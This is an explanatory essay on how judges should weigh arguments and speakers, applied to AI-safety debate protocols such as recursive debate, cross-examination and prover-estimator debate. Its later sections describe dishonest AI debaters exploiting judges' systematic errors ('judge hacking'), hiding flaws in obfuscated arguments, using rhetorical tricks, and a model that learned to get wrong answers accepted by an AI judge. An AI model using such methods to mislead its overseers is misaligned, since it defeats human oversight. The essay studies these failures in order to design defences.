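This explanation leaves out a difference in how strong the two attacks are. In both cases the attack is taken to cut the likelihood ratio of the speaker's word from 199 to 3, and the only difference is that the patient has other reasons to believe the claim. But a doctor's smoking is surely much weaker evidence of unreliability than an investment promoter's lack of conscience, since plenty of people know that smoking is dangerous and smoke anyway. If the doctor's habit lowers r only to 0.95, the patient should still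 be 99.4% sure. A good attack on a speaker has to concern something that would make their statements depend less on the truth.

Even a completely successful attack on a speaker only removes the support the speaker had provided. When r falls to zero, the ratio falls to 1, and the hearer should return to the belief they held before the speaker spoke. If a man who praises Fords turns out to know nothing about cars, the hearer should not conclude that Fords drive badly.

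An attack on the speaker's credibility also doesn't weaken an argument that the hearer can check in full. For example, someone who has followed every step of a proof doesn't need to know whether the mathematician is honest.

### Experts

The same formula applies in the other direction to appeals to experts. In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) built a Bayesian network (a diagram of which quantities depend on which) that treats an expert's expertise and trustworthiness separately. In two experiments, people's ratings of claims backed by an expert broadly matched the model's predictions.

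Expertise and trustworthiness can't easily make up for each other. In the formula, expertise pushes p towards 1 and q towards 0, while trustworthiness raises r. In the table above, an expert who is right 99% of the time, but whom the hearer is only 20% sure is honest, has a ratio of about 1.5, the same as an amateur who is certainly honest but right only 60% of the time. This matters for AI oversight, where the speaker may know far more than the judge and the doubt is about whether it will say what it knows.

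### Do people weigh speakers this way?

Psychologists who study persuasion have often treated an argument's content and its source as alternative influences. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a leading theory in the field, people who care about an issue tend to weigh the arguments, while people who don't tend to rely on cues such as who is speaking. When its proponents have considered people who weigh both, they have suggested that the two effects add up, whereas the Bayesian model predicts that they interact.

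Hahn and colleagues tested this with 97 sixth-form students in South Wales. In one dialogue, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects. He read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from excitingnews@wowee.com. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be, from 0 to 10. Both the number of experiments and the source made a large difference, and the rating for fifty experiments reported in *Science* was higher than adding the two effects would predict.

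In a second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated how strongly they themselves believed that an energy drink called FIZZ would give them energy, before and after reading a message about it. The message contained statistics from scientific tests, endorsements from athletes, or chatter about how the bubbles tingle. It came from either a consumer watchdog or the same dubious email address. Hahn and colleagues again found an interaction, in which the source clearly changed the effect of the endorsements but made no significant difference to the effect of the statistics or the chatter.

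Hahn and colleagues consider this result compatible with the Bayesian model, but part of it doesn't fit well. Better evidence should make little difference when readers distrust its source. Yet statistics persuaded readers of the email significantly more than endorsements did, whereas readers of the watchdog's report showed no significant difference between the two. Belief after the watchdog's statistics averaged only 7.6 out of 10, which Hahn and colleagues take as a sign that a source that isn't fully reliable can convince people only so far. If so, belief in the email should have levelled off sooner. With only 20 people in each condition, this may be due to chance, but readers may also have concluded from the detailed figures that the email was more trustworthy than it looked.

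Some apparent errors may also be reasonable under the model. In classic experiments, people watch an experimenter draw coloured chips from a bag and estimate which of two bags it is, and they change their minds less than Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose one bag is 80% red and the other 20% red. A red chip then has a likelihood ratio of 4, but only 2.8 for someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that the draw is rigged and uninformative. Hahn and colleagues point out that experimenters often did fix the draws in advance. A debate judge who moves less than the evidence seems to warrant may likewise be reasonably allowing for doubts about the debater's reliability, but this explanation could justify almost any amount of stubbornness unless the researcher also measures the judge's trust.

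Oaksford and Hahn ran their own experiment on attacks, in which 32 psychology undergraduates read 16 short dialogues. In one, person A believes that Fords drive better after listening to a man, and person B replies that the man "doesn't know the first thing about cars". The students estimated how convinced A had been at first and how convinced A should be after the attack. When A had strongly believed the claim, the average estimate fell from 71% to 52%, and when A had thought it only possible, it fell from 53% to 37%.

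The dialogues covered three traditional kinds of ad hominem: abuse, as with the Fords; an accusation of bias, as when a woman recommends her father-in-law's company; and an accusation of hypocrisy. In a comparison dialogue, a speaker questioned a scientist's integrity because she had twice tampered with her results. Argumentation theorists do not regard this kind of attack as a fallacy. Overall, the supposed fallacies were about as effective as this legitimate attack. Oaksford and Hahn report that the Bayesian model fitted the ratings very well, but say that the comparison between fallacies and legitimate attacks needs more experiments. Each kind of attack had only one topic, so a poor choice of examples could have hidden a difference.

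Courts sometimes tell jurors to ignore evidence of a witness's past bad character because a lawyer broke the rules by presenting it. In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) measured how far attacks on a speaker changed people's belief in everyday arguments. People were extremely sensitive to whether the attack was relevant, so Bhatia and Oaksford think it highly unlikely that jurors can follow such an instruction. Extending the finding from ordinary conversation to the courtroom is an extrapolation, but it is plausible, and it suggests that telling debate judges to disregard who is speaking may not work.

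### The same rule with different levels of trust

People could follow the same rule for combining evidence and still disagree about whom to trust. Karaslaan, Hohenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Informal Argumentation*, tested this with 114 Turkish students and 100 English speakers, most of them probably British. Participants read dialogues on topics such as cloning and capital punishment. In each, a speaker cited a source of high, medium or low reliability. The sources ranged from a professor writing in an academic journal to a couple interviewed on the street for television.

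The researchers then found the values of r that best fit each person's ratings. The table shows the averages. Its last two columns apply the limit on the ratio given earlier, with a set to 0.5 as in their model.

| Source | r, Turkish | r, English | Highest possible ratio, Turkish | Highest possible ratio, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reliability | 0.93 | 0.90 | 26 | 18 |
| Medium reliability | 0.30 | 0.41 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
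| Low reliability | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The Turkish participants trusted sources clearly less than the English participants did, except for highly reliable sources, where the difference was not statistically significant. Turkish past-tense verbs have to indicate whether the speaker witnessed an event or knows of it indirectly. Turkish participants found arguments with the direct form slightly stronger (0.69 against 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1), but English participants made no such distinction when phrases like "apparently" and "I gather" conveyed the same information.

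Karaslaan and colleagues checked the model by fitting it to half of each group and predicting the average ratings of the other half. It accounted for 93% of the variation in the Turkish ratings and 80% in the English ones. They conclude that both groups combined evidence in the Bayesian way but started from different inputs. The evidence for this is good but not decisive, since a model with eleven adjustable numbers has a lot of room to fit 36 ratings per person. The Turkish participants were also students in class with an average age of 19, while the English speakers were paid online participants with an average age of 34.

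### What a claim reveals about its speaker

So far r has been fixed before the speaker says anything, but hearers also learn about a speaker from what the speaker says. In Bovens and Hartmann's simplest version, a reliable speaker always reports the truth and an unreliable one tosses a coin. If the hearer gives a claim a probability h, a reliable speaker has a probability h of making it, and an unreliable speaker has a probability of one half. The hearer should therefore multiply the odds that the speaker is reliable by h/0.5. This means that when h is below one half, hearing the claim should lower the hearer's trust in the speaker.

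Suppose a hearer is 50% sure that a speaker is reliable, and the speaker then says something the hearer thought only 10% likely. The hearer's belief in the claim should rise to 25%, while trust in the speaker should fall to about 17%. The speaker will then find it harder to convince the hearer of the next claim.

Collins and colleagues tested both directions of this relationship. Participants read, for example, either that drinking plenty is one of the best remedies for a severe cough or that valium is. The claim came from Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Some participants rated the claim before and after learning who had made it, and others rated Michael before and after learning what he had claimed, all on scales from 0 to 10.

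| Average change in rating | Original experiments (99 and 131 people) | Repeats (79 people each) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in the claim, unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust in the source, expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in the source, unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The last result is uncertain because the replication was consistent with no change. A final experiment with 416 people supports it indirectly. Participants read that Michael had told someone else about a cough remedy and later told them that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks. They found the claim about the medicine 0.64 points more convincing if his claim about the cough remedy had been an expected one, although nobody had asked them to think about his reliability.

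Participants also lowered their belief when an unreliable source made a claim. The formula does not allow this as long as p is greater than q, because an unreliable speaker in that model is uninformative, so the ratio never falls below 1. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere have proposed a model in which a source can be anti-reliable, so that its statements are evidence for the opposite. This makes sense for a used-car dealer who has a reason to steer customers towards the worse car. But Collins and colleagues warn that it can also polarize groups if each side treats the other's claims as evidence that those claims are false.

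A debater defending a surprising truth therefore has two disadvantages. The judge starts with a low prior on the answer and may also trust the debater less for defending it.

### Emails edited by ChatGPT

People may also adjust their trust in a speaker because an AI system helped write the message. Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025), in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, recruited 308 professionals and analysed the responses of 232, after removing people who didn't finish, failed attention checks or began with complete certainty. Their method follows that of Madsen and Wong (2023) in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*. Each participant read four exchanges at a fictional London marketing agency, in which one employee emailed advice to another. Participants estimated how likely the recipient was to follow the advice, from 0 to 100, before and after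 reading it. People wrote all the emails, but half the participants saw emails signed "(Edited by ChatGPT)".

The label reduced the effect of the advice by about 7 points, much less than the effect of the sender's reliability (21 points) or the quality of the argument (19 points). Both of these mattered about as much with the label as without it. The Bayesian model accounted for about 86% of the variation in both groups. Karabelnicoff and Madsen find this cautiously reassuring, because people still attended to who was writing and how good the argument was.

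If readers had taken the label as a sign that the sender was less reliable, however, the formula predicts that it would hurt strong arguments more than weak ones. Karabelnicoff and Madsen found no such interaction, so the label seems to have hurt both by roughly the same amount, although a study of this size could have missed a modest interaction. Participants were also predicting what a colleague would do, not judging the advice themselves. The AI system in the story only edited a person's message, whereas an AI debater makes the case itself.

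### A debater with an assigned side

When an experimenter assigns the sides, as in the fusion debate, each debater will assert its assigned answer whether or not that answer is true. The assertion has probability 1 in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1. In the formula, r is 0 and a is 1. Even if both debaters are experts and sound completely certain, their assertions give the judge no evidence about whether the reactor worked, because nothing they know affects which answer they defend.

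If a debater chooses its own answer, as the original proposal for debate allowed, its choice could be evidence for that answer, provided training had made the system more likely to pick true ones. But the judge would need some independent reason to think so, such as the system's record on questions with known answers.

Judges may find it hard to treat a fluent expert's assertion as worthless. Suppose a judge starts at even odds and mistakenly gives an assigned speaker's assertion the ratio of 4.6 used above. In consultancy, where no opponent replies, the judge is then 82% confident in the speaker's answer before hearing any reasons for it. In a debate, the opponent makes the opposite assertion, and if the judge trusts both debaters equally, the two mistakes cancel out. Debate therefore gives some protection against misplaced trust even if neither debater exposes a flaw in the other's case.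 The protection is weaker if one answer seems far-fetched, because the judge may then trust its defender less. That would be an error when the sides are assigned, since the debater didn't choose the answer.

The same problem affects the evidence a debater reports. If a debater on the false side would invent a neutron count, its statement that detectors counted neutrons is worth no more than its statement that the reactor worked. A check gives the report value. Suppose the judge can look up the source, and this exposes nine in ten inventions while genuine reports always pass. A genuine report is then ten times as likely to pass as an invented one, so passing gives a ratio of 10 in favour of the report being genuine. All of that strength comes from the check, and it would be the same whoever made the report. The judge still has to decide how strongly a genuine neutron count supports the answer,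 and to allow for the debater's choice of which genuine evidence to mention.

A judge who can follow every step of an argument doesn't need to trust the speaker. Irving and colleagues' debate about prime numbers works because it ends with a single number that the judge can test. In most debates, the judge relies on the opponent to object to claims the judge can't check.

A concession from an assigned debater can still be strong evidence, even if no one has checked it. A debater who wants to win has no reason to admit a damaging point that is false. If it concedes 20% of true damaging points and 1% of false ones, a concession has a likelihood ratio of 20. But a judge who learns to value concessions this highly gives debaters a reason to concede small points to seem honest, so the ratio applies only to points that seriously damage the debater's case.

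### Copies of one model

Copies of an AI model tend to make the same mistakes because they have the same training, so ten copies that agree don't count as ten independent sources.

Suppose a model has misconceptions that make every copy of it answer one question in ten wrongly. On the other nine, each copy is right 90% of the time, independently of the rest. A single copy is then right 81% of the time, which gives its answer a ratio of about 4.3. As the judge consults more copies, their independent errors average out, but the shared misconceptions remain. The majority's accuracy approaches 90%, so its ratio approaches 9 but never exceeds it. Two independent sources, each as accurate as one copy, would have a combined ratio of about 18 if they agreed, twice the limit for any number of copies.

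Collins and colleagues mention Bovens and Hartmann's result that evidence from several independent sources is not always more compelling than evidence from one. If a single source makes several claims that fit together, the hearer may become more confident that the source is reliable, and this added confidence can support the claims more than a second source would. But such consistency is poor evidence that an AI debater is reliable, because a system that is good at arguing can also make a false story consistent.

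When the two debaters are copies of each other, as in the fusion debate, shared mistakes also make the opponent a weaker check. The ratio of 5 given earlier for an unchallenged claim assumed an opponent who would challenge 80% of false claims and no true ones. If half of all false claims come from a misconception that both copies share, the opponent will challenge only 40% of false claims, and the ratio drops to about 1.7. Agreement between opposed debaters would look like excellent evidence to the judge, even when it came from a shared misconception that neither could have noticed.

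## The view that good argument is a matter of rules

Many argumentation theorists think that an argument is good when the people making it follow certain rules. For example, each side should get to speak, anyone who makes a claim should defend it when asked, and nobody should attack a position that the opponent never took. Two judges may agree on rules like these even if they can't agree on how strong a newspaper report is as evidence.

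The best-known theory of this kind is van Eemeren and Grootendorst's pragma-dialectics, which describes an ideal discussion in four stages. The parties first establish that they disagree, then settle what they both accept and who will defend which view. Next, one side gives reasons and the other tests them. Finally, they decide whether the defender must give up the view. A fallacy is a move that breaks a rule of this discussion and so makes the disagreement harder to settle. For example, a threat is a fallacy because it stops an opponent from disagreeing, and we can recognize this without using probabilities.

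In *Argumentation, Rationality, and Psychology of Reasoning*, Godden (2015) writes that van Eemeren and Grootendorst call a procedure reasonable if it can resolve differences of opinion and its participants accept it. Godden suggests treating reasoning as a social activity in which people justify their views, so its standards need not match how people's minds work. Participants in this activity have duties, such as giving reasons when asked and abandoning a view when someone offers better reasons for another.

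Judging arguments by rules is attractive for AI debate because a referee can usually tell from a transcript whether a debater answered a question, but can't read a likelihood ratio from it. An AI debater can also follow or break the rules however much its internal workings differ from a person's.

Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, used the four stages to criticise ChatGPT's reply to a child who wants to convince their parents to buy a new smartphone. ChatGPT offered a persuasion strategy without questioning whether the child needed the phone, asking why they wanted it or raising counterarguments, and it never changed its position. Musi and colleagues call the example anecdotal, and the criticism is a little unfair, since the child asked for help with persuasion, not a discussion. But the example shows that the theory can identify specific faults in an AI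 system's side of a conversation.

### Schemes and critical questions

Walton's account pays more attention to what an argument is about. He and his colleagues catalogued more than 60 argument schemes, which are common patterns of everyday argument, along with critical questions a listener can ask about them. *A normative framework for argument quality* (Hahn and Hornikx, 2016) discusses the scheme for expert opinion, in which a claim is plausibly true because an expert in the relevant field asserts it. A listener can ask how credible the expert is, whether the claim belongs to the expert's field, what exactly the expert said, whether the expert is trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and whether the assertion is based on evidence.

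A judge who knows nothing about fusion could ask all six questions about a physicist whom a debater cites. Rules can also settle who has to answer. In Carneades, a computer model of argument that Walton helped to design, a debater who cites an expert must respond if the opponent asks about the expert's credibility or evidence. But an opponent who suggests that the expert is dishonest, or that other experts disagree, must first produce some evidence. The reasoning is that the opponent can point to one lie more easily than the debater can prove that the expert has never lied.

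### What the rules leave out

Walton and his colleagues asked whether the listener must accept the claim once the debater has answered all six questions, since there could always be a relevant seventh. Hahn and Hornikx suggest asking whether someone had drugged the expert. The answers also come in degrees. An expert can be fairly credible, and most but not all of the expert's colleagues may agree, but Carneades only classifies a conclusion as acceptable or not.

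Hahn and Hornikx's main objection is that the parties can't use rules of discussion to judge whose arguments are stronger once they have finished arguing. One speaker might say that a drug is safe because fifty trials found no side effects, and another might say so because one trial found none. Both can follow every rule, but the first has a much stronger argument.

An argument can even satisfy a scheme when its reason has nothing to do with its conclusion. One scheme infers a claim from a sign because the claim is generally true when the sign is present. Hahn and Hornikx point out that "The sun will rise tomorrow, because cheese contains milk" satisfies this scheme, since the sun generally rises regardless of what cheese contains. The likelihood ratio of this argument is 1. Rules about who must answer whom have a similar problem. Nobody should have to reply to an irrelevant objection, so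 a referee needs some idea of an objection's strength before applying the rule.

It is also unclear why fitting a common pattern should make an argument good. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) points out that people's conclusions aren't shown to be justified just because they usually argue that way. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's test has a similar problem, because two people can resolve their disagreement by a procedure they both accept and still agree on something false. Hahn and Hornikx think probability theory is better justified, because mathematical results show that people who follow it avoid bets that are certain to lose and make their beliefs as accurate as possible.

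The lists of critical questions can also omit something important, such as whether the people in an appeal to popular opinion formed their opinions independently. Walton and his colleagues even count long deliberation in a group's favour, although discussion can lead members to copy one another. Hahn and Hornikx cite a case in which members are right 60% of the time on their own, but each has a 20% chance of adopting the opinion of a leader who is no more accurate than they are. When the leader is wrong, each other member is right only 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6). The majority in a very large group is therefore right only when the leader is, or 60% of the time, whereas the majority of a very large group of independent voters would almost always be right.

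Hahn and Hornikx propose combining the schemes with Bayes' theorem. The schemes help to identify the relevant questions, and the theorem determines how much each answer matters. In their example, there is a 10% chance that it rained and, separately, a 10% chance that the sprinkler is on. Seeing a wet lawn raises the probability of rain to 49%. The critical question is whether something else could explain the wet lawn, and learning that the sprinkler is on lowers the probability of rain to 11%. All six questions about experts fit into a Bayesian network in the same way, and *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* (2022) develops such a network further.

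Combining the questions with Bayes' theorem is sensible, because a person can use the questions to decide what to find out and the theorem to work out how much the answers should change their belief. But someone still has to supply the probabilities, which is what the rules were supposed to avoid. Researchers on AI debate have the more ambitious idea of designing the rules so that the judge never has to weigh the whole case.

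### Debates that end in one small claim

Irving and colleagues' game about prime numbers ended with the judge testing a single number. More generally, a debater might split a claim into ten smaller claims that together imply it, split each into ten more, and so on for six levels, which gives a million claims at the bottom. If the original claim is false, at least one of the first ten must be false. The opponent picks a false one, the debater has to defend it by splitting it, and after six rounds the judge decides a single small claim. This is called recursion, and it works as long as the opponent can always find a false claim to pick.

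*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates in which people argued about physics problems. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers responded by making both sides list their claims and objections, and then selecting one disputed claim for the next round.

Dishonest debaters could also make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant, depending on which part of the argument came under attack. Barnes and Christiano addressed this with cross-examination. When an AI debater makes a statement, the experimenter saves a copy of the debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has since moved to. A dishonest debater must therefore either fix all the details in advance, so the flaw stays in one place, or risk giving inconsistent answers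 that the opponent can quote to the judge. Nobody can copy a human debater, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

### Obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination doesn't help if neither debater knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. Quick tests show that it is a product of smaller primes, but finding those primes is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that they exist picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If they could always tell, they could find the factors by narrowing the range.

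They call this an obfuscated argument, and logic gives a general method for making one. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that has an even chance of being true, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. The debater can keep splitting claims in a similar way, so that a false claim gives one true and one false claim, and a true claim gives two true ones. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one.

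The dishonest debater can then argue from ignorance that there is no flaw because nobody has found one. But if the opponent can only pick one of the 1,024 claims at random, the failure to find a flaw has a likelihood ratio of about 1.001. So the judge should give the dishonest debater almost no credit for the opponent's silence, but an honest debater with an equally long argument gets almost no credit either.

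Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would be a real problem, because the honest debater could explain that mistakes in the proof behind a primality test are much easier to find than factors. But they could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and there the honest side had no such explanation. An experienced physicist may find an approach suspicious without being able to justify the suspicion to a layperson. They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

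### Protocols for stable arguments

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras took up the second possibility in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, which doesn't require the honest side to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. An honest estimator who knows that one of two claims is false, but not which, can divide its doubt between them. The prover gains nothing from this uncertainty unless it knows better than the estimator where the flaw is.

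This works only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. Li and colleagues also point out that the guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it may fail on a particular one, and that the estimator's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on what the prover does.

Li and colleagues designed a protocol without these two limits. In their example, an AI system called Alice has written a research paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Another AI system, Bob, looks for errors. Everyone agrees beforehand that the assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers.

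1. Alice says which papers are correct and support her. Her answers must add up to the conclusion she is defending.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of her answers at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice then has to defend that answer by splitting it into smaller claims, and the process repeats.
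4. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the last claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

If Alice says that 66 papers support her but the assumption is not in fact justified, at most 49 really do. At least 17 of her 66 answers are then false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one without knowing anything about the papers. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, a single error would overturn the conclusion and Bob's chance could be as low as one in 50. The measure of sensitivity, written ρ and called fractional block sensitivity, is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If ρ is at most 4 at every level and there are d levels, then

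P(Alice loses, if her original claim is false) ≥ 1/4^d

With five levels, Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching Alice in a single run. He would need about 3,100 runs to have a 95% chance of catching her, and each run could end with a question for a person. That is a lot of questions, but far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion needed to check every claim at the bottom level if Alice split each claim into 99 smaller ones.

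The savings depend entirely on the argument. Each split in the obfuscated argument above has a sensitivity of 2, so the argument would pass a limit of 4. Bob would then have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the one false claim among 1,024, so he would save little or nothing compared with checking them all. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on a given argument if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers to questions but no knowledge of how they reach them.

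The protocol makes honesty the best strategy for both debaters on every individual question, whatever the other does. But the guarantee assumes that an honest Alice can find a stable way to split each claim and can work out the right answers to the parts. It also assumes that the rule for combining those answers is correct, and it treats the person's answer at the end as the truth. (Some protocols tolerate a limited number of wrong human answers.)

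Argument strength matters again in the choice of a rule for combining papers. A majority vote gives a small survey the same weight as a large trial, and it counts two papers that rely on the same faulty data as independent sources. A better rule might add up the papers' log likelihood ratios and adjust for dependence between the papers, but someone would have to estimate those ratios before the debate began.

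### Resolving disagreements together

The debaters in all these protocols are opponents, but Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that cooperating debaters can sometimes learn right answers that adversarial ones can't. Jiang and colleagues tested a cooperative method based on human mediation, in which a mediator helps people settle a dispute themselves. Two AI consultants answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and then a weaker AI model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

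They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one consultant was right at the start. The table shows average accuracy over 12 combinations of questions, consultants and judges.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Collaborative method | 62.1% |
| More accurate consultant alone | 64.6% |

Jiang and colleagues report the collaborative method's gain over debate as 12.9%, but it is 12.9 percentage points, or about 26% in relative terms. The gain is large, but debate had done poorly, since choosing one consultant's answer at random would have been right half the time. Using the more accurate consultant's answers would have done slightly better than the collaborative method, although a judge might not know which consultant was more accurate.

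The collaborative method was meant to reduce each disagreement to a point that a weak judge could check, but there is little sign that the judge checked anything. In the cases that Jiang and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini, one of their two weak judges, the consultants agreed 607 times and the judge accepted their answer 605 times. The final accuracy therefore depended mostly on whether the consultants agreed on the right answer, and roughly a third of the time they agreed on the wrong one. With stronger judges, debate outperformed the collaborative method by about 3 percentage points.

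Jiang and colleagues also assume that the consultants are generally honest. The method is therefore useful for getting better answers from helpful models, but offers little protection against two models that both tend to mislead the judge.

### The judge's last step

Each method leaves the judge with a different final task, and in each of them someone still has to weigh reasons somewhere.

| Method | The judge's last task | Where strength still matters |
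|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate | Decide one small claim | In deciding that claim, unless the judge can test it |
| Cross-examination | Compare a debater's answers | In deciding how much an inconsistency damages the case |
| Prover-estimator debate | Decide one small claim | In the estimator's probabilities |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Answer one question | In the combining rule, and often in the answer |
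| Collaborative method | Read the exchange and choose an answer | In the consultants' decisions to change their minds |

A judge can test whether a small number is prime without a theory of argument strength. But in Li and colleagues' example, the last question could be whether one part of a published paper is sound. To answer it, the judge would have to weigh evidence, as in judging the whole case, though the task would be much smaller.

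The judge may also need to be extremely confident to favour the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a final claim, and thought this requirement was probably unreasonable. Their honest arguments already contained around 30 claims when less than half of each argument was written out. If 30 claims each have an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 74%.

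This is one reason debaters need to state probabilities, and scoring those probabilities requires something very close to a likelihood ratio. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead compare the logarithms of the probabilities that the debaters gave to the actual outcome. In base 2, the dishonest debater gains about 0.03 units if the claim is true but loses 7.6 if it is false, so the honest debater comes out about 0.12 units ahead on average.

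Small claims aren't necessarily easy to judge. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and combining those opinions gave unreliable verdicts. If debate is used for training, a few wrong verdicts can cause the debaters to make many more mistakes, according to Lechner and colleagues' model.

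## The view that trained debaters will exploit the judge's errors

In all of these methods, a judge makes the final decision, and the judge will sometimes be wrong. Researchers at AISI, among them Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, think such errors are more dangerous than one would expect from their number. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, warns that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. Even a judge who is usually right can fail if training teaches debaters to do this.

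Random errors are fairly harmless. If a tired judge slips on one question in a hundred, no debater can predict which one, and asking again will usually correct the error. But suppose a judge answers 99 kinds of question correctly and always gets the hundredth kind wrong. A dishonest debater that steers each debate to a random kind of question wins 1% of the time. Since training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever won, the debater will steer towards the hundredth kind more and more often, until it wins nearly every time. The judge would still score 99% on a test with equal numbers of each kind of question.

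A debater can exploit the judge's errors even when an opponent is there to challenge it. In a recursive debate, the opponent chooses which part of the argument to pursue, but only after the debater has split the claim into parts, so the debater can put the falsehood in a part the judge will believe. In the earlier drug test, a drug that began with a 10% chance of being toxic had a 43.8% chance after it showed an effect. Many people would conclude from the test's 10% false alarm rate that the drug is almost certainly toxic. A dishonest debater could build its case from true claims plus the claim that this drug is probably toxic. An honest opponent would pursue that claim because it is false, but the judge would uphold it unless the opponent could explain the arithmetic.

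*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) calls this problem judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that juries could reduce the risk. It also holds that a judge's performance on the worst claims a debater could reach is crucial, which a test on average claims doesn't measure.

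The concern goes beyond debate. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI training relies on human judgement at every stage, and that surprisingly little research has examined the weaknesses of this judgement. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the assumptions needed for debate to make an AI system safe in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Irving regards systematic human error as a weak point in that sketch.

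### Evidence that judges are exploitable

Models learn to exploit AI judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a model learned from an AI judge's approval. Late in one training run, the judge accepted 99.97% of the model's complete wrong answers and 97% of the wrong answers that broke off before the end. That model had no opponent to point out its mistakes. But Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI model as the judge and found that accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose during training, while the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

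Debaters can exploit human judges too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models argue about who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four rhetorical tricks: repeating an early framing of the case, reasoning fallaciously, using professional-sounding jargon, or speaking at greater length. The side accusing the real culprit used the trick in half the rewritten debates, and the side accusing an innocent suspect used it in the rest.

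Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the tricks shifted choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect by itself. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side with the trick, and they chose that side less often than the other participants did (48% against 63%).

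Some features of the study make the result hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side with the trick and moved none away, so the debates don't represent ordinary rhetoric, although training would also select for whatever works. The longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, so judges may have been right to find them somewhat stronger. The other side's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent never got to point out the trick. The study shows that presentation can sway human judges, but not how well an alert opponent could protect them or whether debaters would discover these tricks in training.

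### Irving's model

In a 2025 post, Irving proposed a form of debate for judges who make systematic errors in unknown places. It starts from an imaginary program that puts a huge number of small questions to a person and combines the answers. Running the whole program would give a safe answer but require far too much work, so debate serves as a shortcut. The program can deal with random errors by repeating questions. To deal with systematic errors, it would have to find different questions that avoid them, which Irving thinks is a demanding requirement.

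He assumes instead that the person is wrong on at most a share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which. Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob chooses a rule that flags at most a share ε of the possible questions. Whenever the person answers a flagged question, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes.

If Alice's statement is false and she is relying on the person's errors, an honest Bob can correct exactly those errors. But a dishonest Bob can also overwrite correct answers. Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. Alice's statement is true, and she argues that most of 150 relevant questions have answers in her favour. Even if the person answers all 150 correctly, Bob can reverse 100 of those answers and win. With 300 such questions, Alice would keep 200 and win.

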